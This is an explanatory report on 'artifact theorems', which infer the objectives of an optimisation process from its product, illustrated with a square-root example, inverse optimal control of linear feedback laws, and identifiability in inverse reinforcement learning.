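# Artifact theorems: inferring the objectives of the optimisation process that produced a given artifact

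## What an artifact theorem is

An artifact theorem is a result that lets us infer, from the product of an optimisation process, which objectives could have produced it. An optimisation process here is anything that builds or chooses things according to how well they perform, such as natural selection, the training of a neural network or an engineer's work on a design. The objective is the function the process uses to rank candidates, and the artifact is the product. One can ask what a brain, a trained network or a sorting algorithm was selected for, and how many other objectives would fit it equally well.

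The word "artifact" has a broader meaning here than in ordinary use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* defines an artifact as an object that somebody has intentionally made for a certain purpose. Although nobody intended the human brain, it counts as an artifact here because natural selection shaped it.

### From agents to artifacts

The term comes from research on AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that pursue the goals their makers intend. In *Selection Theorems*, a post on the forum LessWrong, John Wentworth (2021) asked about what he called the type signature of an agent. This covers what kind of data structure could represent the agent's goals or its model of the world, what passes between these parts and the environment, and how they are all embedded in the underlying physical system. He proposed looking for theorems about which type signatures selection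 favours across a broad class of environments.

His main illustration is the coherence theorems, a family of results about betting. A strategy is dominated if some other strategy does at least as well however the bets turn out, and better in at least one case. The theorems show that every undominated strategy is equivalent to assigning probabilities and utilities to the outcomes and maximising expected utility. The proof does not involve selection, so it is a separate premise that evolution, a market or a training run will tend to weed out dominated strategies.

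In the winter of 2022–23 a pseudonymous contributor, DragonGod, reviewed the post for LessWrong's annual review of older posts. DragonGod admired the programme but objected to the word "agent". The coherence theorems assume preferences that never change, that do not depend on the route taken to an outcome, and that can compare any two options. Humans do not fit that description, and neither do financial markets, though markets are fairly hard to exploit. Base language models (models trained only to predict text) are powerful systems that do not look much like agents either. Describing a pocket calculator as an agent does not help anyone predict what it will do. Some optimisation process produced each of these things, so DragonGod replaced Wentworth's "agent" with "artifact".

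That change splits the programme into two kinds of theorem. A constructor theorem starts from an objective and a space of candidates and derives the type of artifact that optimisation will select. An artifact theorem works in the other direction, deriving the objectives from the artifact type. A type is a set of properties that a group of artifacts share, at any level of detail. DragonGod's example is that one person can belong to the types "human", "male" and "Nigerian".

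The review presents the two as duals, which makes inferring the objective from the artifact sound easier than it is. Suppose someone proves that every objective with property P selects artifacts of type T. Then an artifact that lacks T is not the optimum of any objective with P. But an artifact that has T need not come from an objective with P, because objectives without P may also select T. Wentworth mentions that sessile animals, which stay fixed in one place, do not usually develop brains, and asks whether anyone can turn this into a theorem. If somebody did, a brain would be evidence that its owner's ancestors moved about, but it would not follow that the brain is for movement.

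Alongside the definition, DragonGod asks what class of problems the objectives belong to, whether they can be given a type as the artifacts are, and what properties members of that type have. He also asks which of those properties are necessary to select for the artifact type and which are sufficient. Necessary properties define a parent type that contains every objective that selects for the artifact type, while sufficient properties define narrower child types whose members all select for it. A proof of sufficiency is a constructor theorem. The new work is in proving necessity, which requires a claim about all rival objectives, including those nobody has thought of.

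Nobody appears to have taken up the term. The tag page for LessWrong's *Selection Theorems* lists posts up to January 2026, none with a title about artifact theorems, and the tag's definition is still about agents. DragonGod's posts, which run to October 2024, include no follow-up under that heading, although the review ends with the hope that artifact theorems for general intelligence would help to make very capable systems safe. Work on the forward half of the programme has gone further. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) cites Wentworth and proves quantitative selection theorems. These show that an agent must contain particular kinds of memory and predictive state if its average shortfall from the best possible performance is low across certain structured families of prediction tasks. The structure required depends on the family of tasks. This is encouraging for attempts to infer tasks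 from structure, because internal structure can only be evidence about past tasks if different tasks would have left different structure.

Wentworth had already briefly suggested working backward. One of his tips for newcomers is to start with a plausible type signature and then work out which selection processes would produce it. Control theorists, biologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists have also asked the question, under other names, about artifacts in their own fields.

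### The producer's objective and the product's goal

Some artifacts have goals of their own, which are easy to confuse with the objective that shaped the artifact. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) distinguishes the base objective, by which the outer process selects, from a mesa-objective, which the artifact itself pursues if it runs a search of its own.

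Humans are the standard example. Natural selection approximately ranks organisms by inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly their success in passing on their genes through their own offspring and those of relatives. Human brains do not store that objective. People want food, company and the respect of their neighbours, and many use contraception. They also build computers, which has no precedent in the evolutionary record. Selection for the same base objective also produced plants, which are not trying to achieve anything.

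An artifact theorem concerns the base objective. A product's goals are part of the evidence for that objective, just as a taste for sugar is evidence that calories once mattered to fitness, but they don't directly reveal it. *Risks from Learned Optimization* also defines a behavioural objective, the one that a system's behaviour appears to optimise, and notes that every object has one if the standard is loose enough. A bottle cap's behavioural objective, for example, is to behave like a bottle cap. Trivial answers of this kind are the main hazard of the subject, and they arise as soon as one writes the problem down.

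### The problem stated formally

Let X be the configuration space, the set of candidates from which the process could have chosen. Let F be a class of objectives, each of them a function f that gives every candidate in X a score, with higher scores better. (A cost counts with a minus sign.) Often f is an average of performance over a problem class, so a change in the mix of problems changes f even if the scoring of each single problem stays the same. For an artifact x in X, the set to find is

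O(x) = { f in F : f(x) ≥ f(y) for every y in X },

which contains the objectives for which x is optimal. Real processes seldom reach the optimum, so in practice one wants a looser set that also admits objectives for which x is nearly optimal.

Whether O(x) is informative depends on F. If F contains all functions on X, O(x) is never empty and never informative. It always includes the constant functions, which are trivial objectives that fit every artifact because all candidates tie for first place. It also includes a function built to fit x, which scores x at 1 and everything else at 0. This is the same problem as in the bottle cap example. To prove an artifact theorem, we must first limit F on grounds that come from outside the artifact, and the theorem is only as good as those grounds.

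Four questions come straight out of the definition, and they apply to any case.

1. Is the set empty? If it is, no objective in F accounts for the artifact. Either the process was after something outside F, or it never reached an optimum, or X contains candidates that were never really available.
2. How large is the set? Different objectives for which the same artifact is optimal are equivalent objectives, and no study of the artifact's performance can separate them.
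3. What do its members share? A property common to all of them is a necessary one, and it can be worth knowing even when the set is far too large to yield a single answer.
4. What changes if the process stopped short of the optimum? The true objective may then lie outside O(x) altogether, while some wrong one lies inside.

### A worked example: 1.41421356237

The smallest artifact on DragonGod's list is the number 1.41421356237, which Newton's method produces as an approximation to the square root of 2. We can treat this as an optimisation problem whose objective is to minimise (x² − 2)², which is lowest where x² − 2 equals zero.

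The objective (x − 1.41421356237)² also has its minimum at the artifact, which differs from √2 by about 3 × 10⁻¹². If the set of candidates X is the whole real line, the strict definition therefore excludes the true objective and keeps the one constructed to fit the artifact. If X contains only numbers between 1 and 2 with eleven decimals, the artifact is exactly optimal under both. The result thus depends on the set of candidates as much as on the set of objectives.

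We now limit F to costs of the form (ax² + bx + c)², where a, b and c are whole numbers from −10 to 10 and a is not zero. There are 20 × 21 × 21 = 8,820 such quadratics. This excludes the made-to-measure rival, because its coefficients would need eleven decimals. Ten of the quadratics are nonzero whole-number multiples of x² − 2, from −5 to 5 times. These have the same roots, so they are equivalent objectives. It remains to check whether any of the other 8,810 has a root that starts with the same eleven decimals.

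Substituting √2 into p(x) = ax² + bx + c gives m + b√2, where m = 2a + c. Multiplying this by m − b√2 gives m² − 2b², a whole number. Since √2 is irrational, that number is zero only when m and b are both zero, which makes p a multiple of x² − 2. For every other quadratic, it is at least 1 in size. The factor m − b√2 is at most 30 + 10√2 in size, about 44.1, so p(√2) is at least 0.022 away from zero. Between 1 and 1.5 the slope of p is never steeper than 40, so any root of such a p is more than 0.0005 from √2. The eleven decimals place the artifact within 0.00000000001 of √2, far closer than any rival's root can be.

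The bound is cautious. Checking the few quadratics that come close shows that the nearest other root is about 1.41824, from 8x² − 5x − 9. It already differs in the third decimal, so 1.414 would have been enough within this class. In a larger class, even eleven decimals are too few, because the artifact is an exact root of 10¹¹x² − 141421356237x, which also has whole-number coefficients.

If a process stops early, its artifact can strongly support the wrong objective, rather than just leave the right one uncertain. Newton's method for x² − 2 replaces each guess g with the average of g and 2/g. Starting from 1, it gives 1.5, then 1.41667, then 1.4142157, then 1.4142135623747. Someone who found 1.5 and assumed the process had finished would infer 4x² − 9, of which 1.5 is an exact root, and would reject x² − 2. After the second step, the number is still closer to a root of 8x² − 5x − 9 than to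 √2. x² − 2 is the best fit only from the third step on.

The method also can't be inferred from the digits. Bisection starts from an interval that contains the root, halves it, keeps the half in which x² − 2 changes sign, and repeats. Forty halvings of the interval from 1 to 2 give 1.41421356237, the same eleven decimals that Newton's method reaches in four steps. The only evidence of the method is in the error, which rounding removes. Before rounding, Newton's fourth step gives the fraction 665857/470832, whereas bisection from whole-number endpoints can only produce fractions whose denominator is a power of 2.

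### Optimisation power

"Nearly optimal" still needs a measure. A rule such as "within 0.01 of the top score" fails because dividing the objective by a large enough number brings every candidate within 0.01. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) proposed a measure that uses only the ranking. It is the negative base-2 logarithm, in bits, of the fraction of candidates that rank at least as high as the one achieved. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), the second best of eight outcomes scores 2 bits, because two of the eight are at least that good. *How to measure optimisation power* gives 19.9 bits for a one-in-a-million result. If there are infinitely many candidates, a probability distribution over them has to replace the count.

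The artifact 1.41421356237 ranks first under (x² − 2)² among the 10¹¹ numbers with eleven decimal places from 1 up to 2, so it scores 36.5 bits. Under a constant objective all candidates tie, so the artifact scores 0 bits. The score therefore rules out trivial objectives, but not the made-to-measure objective, under which the artifact also scores 36.5 bits.

Yudkowsky illustrated this difficulty with thirty coin flips that give a random-looking string, and asked how one knows that no mind wanted exactly that string. His answer is that a statement of what the optimiser wants, plus how powerful it is, has to shorten the total description of what happens. The square root can be used to test this rule. Naming the made-to-measure target takes 36.5 bits and explains 36.5 bits, so there is no gain. Naming one quadratic out of 8,820 takes 13.1 bits, and x² − 2 explains the same 36.5 bits, a saving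 of more than 23 bits. This saving depends on everyone having already agreed on the class of quadratics, which is again the outside assumption.

One objection to the measure, from a commenter under Yudkowsky's post, is that a high score is not always evidence of an optimiser. If any optimiser present would have achieved at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against there being one. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. Pressing the first scores vastly more bits than pressing the second, though both are equally easy. The same commenter argued that choosing the default distribution, which determines how likely a taco is in a desert or in Berkeley, is nearly the whole problem. This is a serious worry for an artifact such as a brain, because nobody has a list of the brains that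 could have existed, let alone their probabilities. Yudkowsky expected exact values to be unobtainable for most real problems. The research group Dovetail uses "optimization power" to mean optimisation per unit of time, but this report uses the term in Yudkowsky's sense.

DragonGod needs the measure because the whole approach rests on the assumption that any two optimisation processes with the same objective, configuration space and optimisation power can be treated as identical. DragonGod ignores the mechanism, much as computer scientists ignore hardware when they study how an algorithm's running time grows with its input. For theorems about the limit of optimisation, DragonGod ignores optimisation power as well.

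Newton's method and bisection support the assumption, at least to eleven decimals. But if X includes negative numbers, −1.41421356237 scores exactly as well as the positive root, with the same number of bits. Newton's method finds the positive root from a start at 1 and the negative root from a start at −1. The sign of the artifact then depends on the starting point, which we are supposed to be able to ignore under the assumption. This is a minor problem when only two candidates tie, but ties are normal in a trained classifier, where a vast number of different weight settings can fit the training data equally well.

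## A feedback controller and the costs it minimises

A feedback controller is a rule for adjusting a machine based on measurements of it, as when cruise control opens the throttle on a hill. Engineers often get such a rule by writing down a cost and computing the rule that minimises it. Since the 1960s, some have also asked which costs a given rule minimises. Each cost here has exactly one best rule, so candidate rules never tie, but the rule doesn't identify the cost because many costs share the same best rule.

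### From a cost to a pair of gains

Take a mass of one unit that slides along a line without friction. Its position is x, its velocity is v, and the controller pushes it with a force u, so that v changes at the rate u. Position and velocity together make up the state, the numbers that fix the future motion once one knows the future pushes. Linear state feedback makes the push a weighted sum of the state variables:

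u = −k1·x − k2·v.

The gain k1 works like a spring that pulls the mass back to zero, and k2 works like a damper. The pair (k1, k2) is the artifact, and the alternatives are all the other ways of pushing the mass that eventually bring it to rest at zero. The rule needs accurate measurements of the whole state at all times, which is unrealistic for many practical systems, according to the textbook chapter *Optimal Linear State Feedback Control Systems*.

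A quadratic cost adds up weighted squares over all future time:

J = ∫ (q1·x² + q2·v² + r·u²) dt.

The weight q1 penalises being away from zero, q2 penalises moving and r penalises effort. For larger systems, engineers collect the state variables in a vector z that moves according to ż = Az + Bu, and write the cost as ∫ (zᵀQz + uᵀRu) dt. Q can also weight products of two state variables. Minimising such a cost is called the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) problem.

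The solution goes through the lowest total cost attainable from a given state, which has the form zᵀPz. The matrix P solves the Riccati equation,

AᵀP + PA − PBR⁻¹BᵀP + Q = 0,

and the best rule is u = −Kz, with the gain K = R⁻¹BᵀP. For the mass, with r = 1 and no product weights, this comes down to k1² = q1 and k2² = q2 + 2·k1. Weights of 1 on position and 2 on velocity therefore give the gains (1, 2). A weight of 1 on position alone gives (1, 1.41), and a mass released from rest then overshoots zero by about 4% of its starting distance. A positive weight on velocity only adds damping, so no cost of this form gives a bouncier controller.

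### Kalman's test

In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* (1964), Rudolf Kalman looked for properties that all optimal control laws share, whatever cost they minimise. *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems* (Obermayer and Muckler, 1965) lists the restrictions he needed. The system and the control law are linear with constant coefficients, the controller measures every state variable, there is a single control variable, and the cost is quadratic. The control variable must be able to take the system from any state to any other, and any change of state must show up in the controller's response.

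Kalman's test uses the return difference. If we cut the connection between the controller and the motor, and feed the motor a push of size 1 that oscillates at frequency ω, the mass swings, and the controller measures the swing and sends back a push of −L. Here L = K(iωI − A)⁻¹B is a complex number that records both size and timing. The return difference is the push that went in minus the push that came back, which is 1 + L. Kalman proved that a stable law is optimal for some quadratic cost with a nonnegative state part if and only if |1 + L| is at least 1 at every frequency. As Obermayer and Muckler explain, this means the feedback has to reduce the effect of variations in the components it acts through.

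One half of the proof is short. With r = 1, rearranging the Riccati equation shows that |1 + L|² equals 1 plus the state cost of the swing. The state cost is never negative, so |1 + L|² is at least 1. The other half is harder because it requires constructing a cost from the amount by which |1 + L|² exceeds 1.

For the mass, a push of size 1 produces a swing of size 1/ω in velocity and 1/ω² in position. The return difference works out as

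|1 + L|² = 1 + (k2² − 2·k1)/ω² + k1²/ω⁴.

At high frequencies the middle term outweighs the last, so the test requires k2² ≥ 2·k1. This means the damping ratio, k2/(2√k1), must be at least 0.707. At a ratio of 1, the mass returns as fast as it can without overshooting. The state cost of the swing is q2/ω² + q1/ω⁴, and matching this to the terms in the formula gives a weight of k1² on position and k2² − 2·k1 on velocity.

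The gains (1, 2) pass the test, with recovered weights of 1 and 2. The recovered weights for (1, 1) are 1 and −1, and the return difference drops to 0.87 at ω = √2, so those gains fail. They still make a usable controller, which brings the mass to rest after an overshoot of about 16%, small enough not to matter for some purposes. But they minimise no cost in Kalman's class, so whoever chose them either minimised a cost outside that class or did not optimise.

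### Other costs with the same gains

A controller that passes the test could be minimising any of many costs. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change which controller is optimal, so setting r = 1 is a harmless convention. Adding 2q·x·v to the cost doesn't change it either, though this is less obvious. Since 2·x·v is the rate at which x² changes, the added term integrates to q times the change in x². The mass always ends at zero, so the total is −q·x(0)² however the mass is pushed. If q is positive, the term adds to the cost while the mass moves away from zero and subtracts the same amount as it moves back. The counterpart in reinforcement learning is reward shaping.

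For the gains (1, 2), the state part of the cost becomes x² + 2q·x·v + 2·v². It stays nonnegative while |q| is at most √2, so even within Kalman's class these gains are optimal for an interval of costs. Relative to the weight on effort, every cost in the interval has a weight of 1 on position and 2 on velocity. These two weights are necessary properties in the sense of an artifact theorem, but the weight on the product x·v cannot be recovered.

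In *A Note on the General Inverse Problem of Optimal Control Theory*, Casti (1974) derived an equation for all the state costs that lead to the same linear control law. He found that the state cost is unique only when B is square and invertible, meaning that the system has as many independent inputs as state variables. With R fixed, a system with n state variables and m independent inputs leaves (n − m)(n − m + 1)/2 numbers in the state cost free, though requiring that cost to be nonnegative may limit their values. The mass has only one free number, while a system with ten state variables and a single motor has 45.

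The equivalent objectives also include non-quadratic ones. Casti (1980), in *On the general inverse problem of optimal control theory*, gave necessary and sufficient conditions for two integral criteria to yield the same feedback law under fixed dynamics, with quadratic costs as a special case. Obermayer and Muckler cite a related result by Sherman (1958) that, for Gaussian signals, the predictor that minimises the mean squared error is also the best under any other symmetrical penalty that grows with the size of the error. A quadratic cost may therefore be only the most convenient of many equivalent objectives.

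### What negative weights let in

In *Inverse Problem of Linear Optimal Control* (1973), Antony Jameson and Eliezer Kreindler treated systems with several inputs and dropped the requirement that the state cost never be negative. Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator*, restate their conditions. These concern the matrix KB, which describes how the controller answers a small kick delivered through its own inputs. With the law written as u = −Kz, they are:

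- KB has as many linearly independent real eigenvectors as there are inputs;
- none of its eigenvalues is negative;
- KB has the same rank as K.

For the mass, KB is the single number k2, so any positive k2 satisfies all three. The gains (1, 1) now pass, as an optimum for the cost x² − v² + u². Since this cost pays the mass for moving fast, one might expect it to have no minimum. But for any push that brings the mass to rest, integration by parts gives

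∫ (x² − v² + u²) dt = (x(0) + v(0))² + ∫ (u + x + v)² dt.

The first term on the right depends only on the initial state, and the second is zero exactly when the controller follows the law u = −x − v. Oscillating would add more to the cost through distance or effort than it would subtract through speed.

The result means little, because the cost on the right-hand side, (u + x + v)², only penalises departures from the law. It was constructed to fit that law, just as (x − 1.41421356237)² was constructed to fit the square root of 2. One can rewrite such a cost as separate costs on state and effort for any k1 and any positive k2. Kalman's rules also require that the rewritten cost never be negative, and (1, 1) fails this requirement. Without it, even a negative k1, which drives the mass away from zero, can be optimal over a finite time if the cost includes a suitable term for the final state.

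With two inputs, the 1973 conditions rule out some stable laws. For example, if a controller directly sets the velocity of a point in the plane, B is the identity matrix. With K = [1, 1; −1, 1], the controller steers the point to the origin in a spiral. The eigenvalues of KB are 1 + i and 1 − i, which are not real, so no quadratic cost with separate terms for state and effort makes the spiral optimal. This is because the optimal velocity for such a cost points down the steepest slope of the bowl zᵀPz, with distance measured by R, and a path of steepest descent does not circle the bottom.

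Even the spiral becomes optimal if the cost can include products of state and control. Kreindler and Jameson (1972), in *Optimality of linear control systems*, showed that with such a cross term, every linear system with feedback from the current state is optimal for some quadratic cost. If the cost can also include derivatives of the control, the result extends to controllers with their own internal dynamics, as long as they are linear, finite-dimensional and smooth enough. The simplest cost with a cross term, |u + Kz|², works for any K because it is zero when the controller follows its law, u = −Kz, and positive otherwise.

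| Law | State cost never negative | Negative state cost allowed | State–control products allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass, gains (1, 2) | optimal | optimal | optimal |
| Mass, gains (1, 1) | not optimal | optimal | optimal |
| Mass, gains (1, 0), a spring with no damper | not optimal | not optimal | optimal |
| Point steered in a spiral | not optimal | not optimal | optimal |

What "optimal" means for a controller therefore depends on the class of costs. In Kalman's class, it means that the mass has a damping ratio of at least 0.707, which someone could check with a stopwatch. In the class with cross terms, every linear law is optimal, including those that nobody optimised, so optimality is no evidence of where a law came from. Obermayer and Muckler noted in 1965 that a suitable loss function can make any control system optimal, even an unstable one.

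### Reading the objectives of human operators

Other researchers had claimed that a person tracking a target on a display optimises some internal criterion, and Obermayer and Muckler tried to compute it by solving the inverse problem. They took published linear models of human operators, ignored the reaction delay, set the control weight to 1 and solved for the weights on the state variables. To have enough equations, they allowed weights only on the squares of these variables, not on their products.

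The simplest models gave positive weights, but many of the more complicated ones gave some negative weights. In one set of eight models, the weight on the third state variable was always negative, which would mean that the operators preferred more of that kind of error. Obermayer and Muckler interpreted these results cautiously because they had few subjects, with little consistency between them. They suggested that people might minimise something other than a quadratic cost, such as the absolute error. They also suspected that the models had left out some of what the operators responded to, such as higher derivatives of the error. When they added one such variable to a model, a moderate weighting was enough to remove the negative weights.

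The ban on products could also have produced negative weights. Obermayer and Muckler split each system into parallel first-order parts with the same input. Suppose two such parts, x1 and x2, decay at rates 1 and 3. The state cost 2(x1 − x2)² is never negative, but it ranks all inputs exactly as x1² − x2² does, because the two costs differ by a term that integrates to a constant. Anyone who allows only squares will find the second cost and conclude that the operator likes x2 to be large. A negative weight in their results therefore doesn't by itself show that an operator fails Kalman's test.

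Obermayer and Muckler also warn about controllers that engineers design. With fast computers, engineers had begun trying one set of weights after another until the resulting controller looked good. The report quotes two of them, Reynolds and Rynaski, who admitted that the real criterion was the judgment they applied along the way. A perfect inverse method would return only the last set of weights that such an engineer typed into the design tool, and we still wouldn't know what the engineer wanted.

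### When the weights can be recovered

The costs so far cover an infinite time, and the gains that minimise them are constant. If the task ends at a fixed time T, the best gains change as T approaches. For the mass, the added term 2q·x·v now integrates to q(x(T)² − x(0)²), and x(T) depends on the force the controller applies. If the cost does not penalise the final state, both gains fall to zero at T, and the position gain reaches zero with a slope of −q. Someone who watches the last moments can therefore find q, which cannot be inferred from a constant-gain controller.

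This works only if the terminal cost is known. If it is also unknown, subtracting q·x(T)² from it cancels the effect of the added term, and the controller again minimises both costs, unless the restrictions on negative costs rule out the subtraction. Recent theorems on unique recovery all restrict the class of costs in some such way.

Cao and colleagues infer R, the matrix that weights control effort, from the system, the state cost, the terminal cost and the gains K(t) over the whole period. Most earlier work had assumed R was known, usually as the identity matrix. They show that R is unique if and only if the rows of K(t) are linearly independent over that period. If two motors always push in a fixed proportion, for example, the condition fails, and the behaviour doesn't determine how the weight on effort is divided between them. For such cases, they describe the full set of matrices that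 R could be. They also give a second method that uses the gains at only a few moments and does not need the state cost.

Yu, Ni and Jiang (2026), in *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse LQR with Unknown Dynamics*, assume that the observer does not know the system either. If the gains are constant, the observer cannot identify the system from the records. Under the gains (1, 2), the unit mass accelerates at −x − 2v. A mass of two units, attached to a suitable spring and damper and pushed by the same law, would accelerate at the same rate, so the records of state and push would be identical. The observer can determine only the combination A − BK, not A and B separately. Over a finite horizon, K changes with time while A and B do not, so the observer can isolate B by comparing two moments with different gains.

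This works only if the starting states are varied enough, the gains vary enough over time, and any change in the cost would violate the optimality conditions. Yu and colleagues define a computable index for each requirement. They also fix the overall scale of R and assume that the terminal cost is a known multiple of the state cost. Under these assumptions, positive indices guarantee that the data determine the true system and weights, rather than others that would produce the same behaviour. For noisy measurements, they prove that the estimates converge to the true values, with error bounds that grow quickly as any index approaches zero. The index for gain variation is exactly zero when the controller's gains are constant.

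These are strong results, but they assume that the trajectories are optimal for some cost in the class, apart from measurement noise. The guarantee does not apply if the controller was a compromise reached by trial and error, or a person doing their best. The results depend just as much on the assumption about the final charge. Yu and colleagues note that designers commonly use a proportional charge, which reasonably justifies the assumption for engineered controllers but hardly does so for human operators.

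Many real controllers plan over a finite horizon, but apply only the first action before planning again. *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) shows that this loses most of the information that a finite horizon offers. Since the horizon always has the same length, the first action follows a fixed rule, which is linear in the state if the cost is purely quadratic. With n state variables and m inputs, that rule contains m × n numbers, so it can determine at most m × n unknown weights, however long one observes the controller. For a mass on a line, the rule contains two numbers, but the state cost has three weights. Linear terms in the cost, such as those from a preferred position other than zero, can add up to m more numbers to the rule.

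Predicting the controller is much easier than identifying its cost. Jin and colleagues prove that all costs that reproduce the observed actions also give the same actions at every state in the affine hull of the observed states (the line through two states, or the plane through three). Three observed states that do not lie on one line are therefore enough to predict the mass's controller at any position and velocity, though its cost remains unknown. In simulations, they also re-optimised an inferred cost for other planning horizons and predicted the actions accurately, even with noisy observations.

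The proof assumes the same dynamics and planning horizon, so costs that were equivalent can lead to different controllers when the system changes. For example, x² + 2v² + u² and the made-to-measure cost (u + x + 2v)² both give the constant gains (1, 2) at the original mass. If the mass doubles, a designer who minimises the first cost will choose the gains (1, 2.45), while one who minimises the second will keep (1, 2). Adding 2q·x·v to the first cost still makes no difference, because velocity is the rate of change of position whatever the mass.

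## A policy and the rewards that would explain it

The kind of feedback controller just described steers a linear, deterministic system. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward, covers a much wider range of systems. Its standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in one of a set of states and takes one of a set of actions, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each step. Later rewards count for less, because a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

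A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and an optimal policy has the largest expected total of discounted rewards. Here the policy is the artifact, the reward function is the objective, and the configuration space contains every possible policy.

In RAND's *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control* (1963), Richard Bellman and Robert Kalaba asked which criterion functions lead to a given optimal policy, given the constraints on the system. Machine learning researchers call this problem inverse reinforcement learning, after Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Ng and Russell wanted to use it to find out what reward a natural system is optimising, which is the question an artifact theorem is meant to answer, and to let machines learn a skill from an expert.

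### The Ng–Russell inequality

Suppose that the reward depends only on the state, and write the rewards as a vector R with one entry per state. Let P_a be the matrix of transition probabilities when the agent takes action a, and let P_π be the matrix when it follows the policy π. Ng and Russell's theorem, which Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate, is that π is optimal if and only if, for every action a,

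(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

in every entry.

The factor (I − γP_π)⁻¹R equals the sum R + γP_πR + γ²P_π²R + ⋯, which gives the value of each state, meaning the total discounted reward the agent can expect from there if it follows π forever. Multiplying by P_a gives the expected value of the next state after action a, and multiplying by P_π gives the same for the policy's own action. The inequality therefore requires that, in every state, the expected value of the next state is at least as high under the policy's action as under any other. The reward for the current state drops out because the agent receives it whatever it does. Checking one-step departures is enough because a policy that no such departure can improve is optimal.

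Take two states, 1 and 2, and two actions, "stay" and "switch". The policy to explain goes to state 2 and stays there. Its values are

V(2) = R(2)/(1 − γ) and V(1) = R(1) + γV(2),

so V(2) − V(1) = R(2) − R(1). Staying in state 1 and switching out of state 2 are the only departures, and each of them puts the agent in state 1 instead of state 2. Both conditions therefore reduce to V(2) ≥ V(1), and the consistent rewards are exactly those with R(2) ≥ R(1), whatever the discount factor.

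The set includes (0, 1), but also (−5, −4), which penalises the agent in both states, and (0, 0), under which every policy is optimal. The only necessary property of the reward is the ordering of the two states.

The policies "always stay" and "always switch" are optimal only for trivial objectives, those with R(1) = R(2), because for either policy one condition requires V(2) ≥ V(1) and the other requires V(1) ≥ V(2). No reward on states alone can therefore explain why an agent that always stays was selected over the alternatives. A penalty for moving could explain it, but that is a reward on actions.

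Infinitely many rewards usually satisfy the inequality, so Ng and Russell chose the one under which the policy's actions beat the next best by the widest margin, with a penalty for large rewards. Amin and Singh call such rules heuristics, which seems right, because the policy gives no evidence that the margin was wide rather than narrow.

### Rewards that share an optimal policy

As with the controller's cost, multiplying every reward by a positive number leaves the optimal policy unchanged. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, notes that adding the same constant to every step is also harmless, but only when something fixes or controls the length of the episode. An agent that loses 1 per step until it reaches an exit will hurry, but if we add 2 to every step, it gains 1 for each step it delays.

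Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell described a less obvious equivalence, potential shaping, in 1999. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state and replace the reward for moving from s to s′ by

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent gains Φ on entering each state and loses it on leaving, so these terms cancel along any path. The only term left is −Φ of the starting state, which no policy can change. The free cross term in the controller's cost works the same way.

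In the two-state world, let the agent receive a reward of 0.5 for every step that ends in state 2, with γ = 0.9, and set Φ(1) = 0 and Φ(2) = 10. After shaping, the reward is 9.5 for moving to state 2, −0.5 per step for staying there, and −10 for moving back. The best policy is still to go to state 2 and stay, even though the reward for staying is now negative. Someone who read the shaped reward as a list of likes and dislikes would conclude that the agent dislikes state 2.

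Shaping preserves optimal policies in every environment. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) showed which other rewards an observer cannot tell apart when the environment is fixed. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, a reward of 1 in both cases is equivalent to a reward of 2 in one and 0 in the other, since only the average matters. They also characterised every change of reward that leaves the optimal actions the same. The new reward can give each state any value, as long as the reward for each optimal action is exactly enough to produce that value and the reward for every other action is less than enough, by any amount.

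With n states, k actions and one optimal action per state, this recipe has n values and n(k − 1) shortfalls to choose. That makes nk free numbers, as many as the reward function has entries. An optimal policy in one environment therefore limits the possible reward functions but doesn't determine any of their entries.

An imperfect agent can be better evidence of its reward than an optimal one. Skalse and colleagues consider an agent that takes worse actions with a probability that falls exponentially with how much worse they are. The frequencies of its actions then show both which actions are better and by how much, so the reward is ambiguous only up to shaping and changes that average out over next states. But this inference requires the agent to make mistakes in exactly the way the observer assumes, and Skalse and colleagues point out that people rarely do.

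Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give the full set of rewards for a closely related agent. It maximises reward plus λ times the entropy of its choices, a measure of how random they are. For a policy π(a|s) that gives every action some probability, pick any function v on the states. Exactly one reward then makes π optimal with v as its values:

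f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ·E[v(s′)],

where E is the average over the next state. The reward has n × k entries, and the policy supplies n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves n free. In the two-state world the reward has four entries, of which the policy determines two combinations.

Later work has extended this result, but the ambiguity remains. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves, for very general states and actions, including continuous ones, that the reward in a fixed environment is identifiable only up to shaping and changes on events that have probability zero under the optimal policy. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes two normalisations, one from econometrics and one from machine learning, that single out one reward from the set. *Efficient Reward Identification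 In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes sparsity and low rank. The policy itself provides no evidence for these normalisations or assumptions.

### The same agent in other environments

An observer who can change the environment learns much more. Amin and Singh imagine an experimenter who can choose any transition probabilities and watch how a perfectly rational agent, whose reward depends only on the state, responds to each choice. They start with the stay-or-switch world, where the agent's choice to stay in s or switch to s′ shows which state has the higher reward. One experiment can compare many separate pairs of states this way, and repeating it as a knockout tournament finds the best and worst states.

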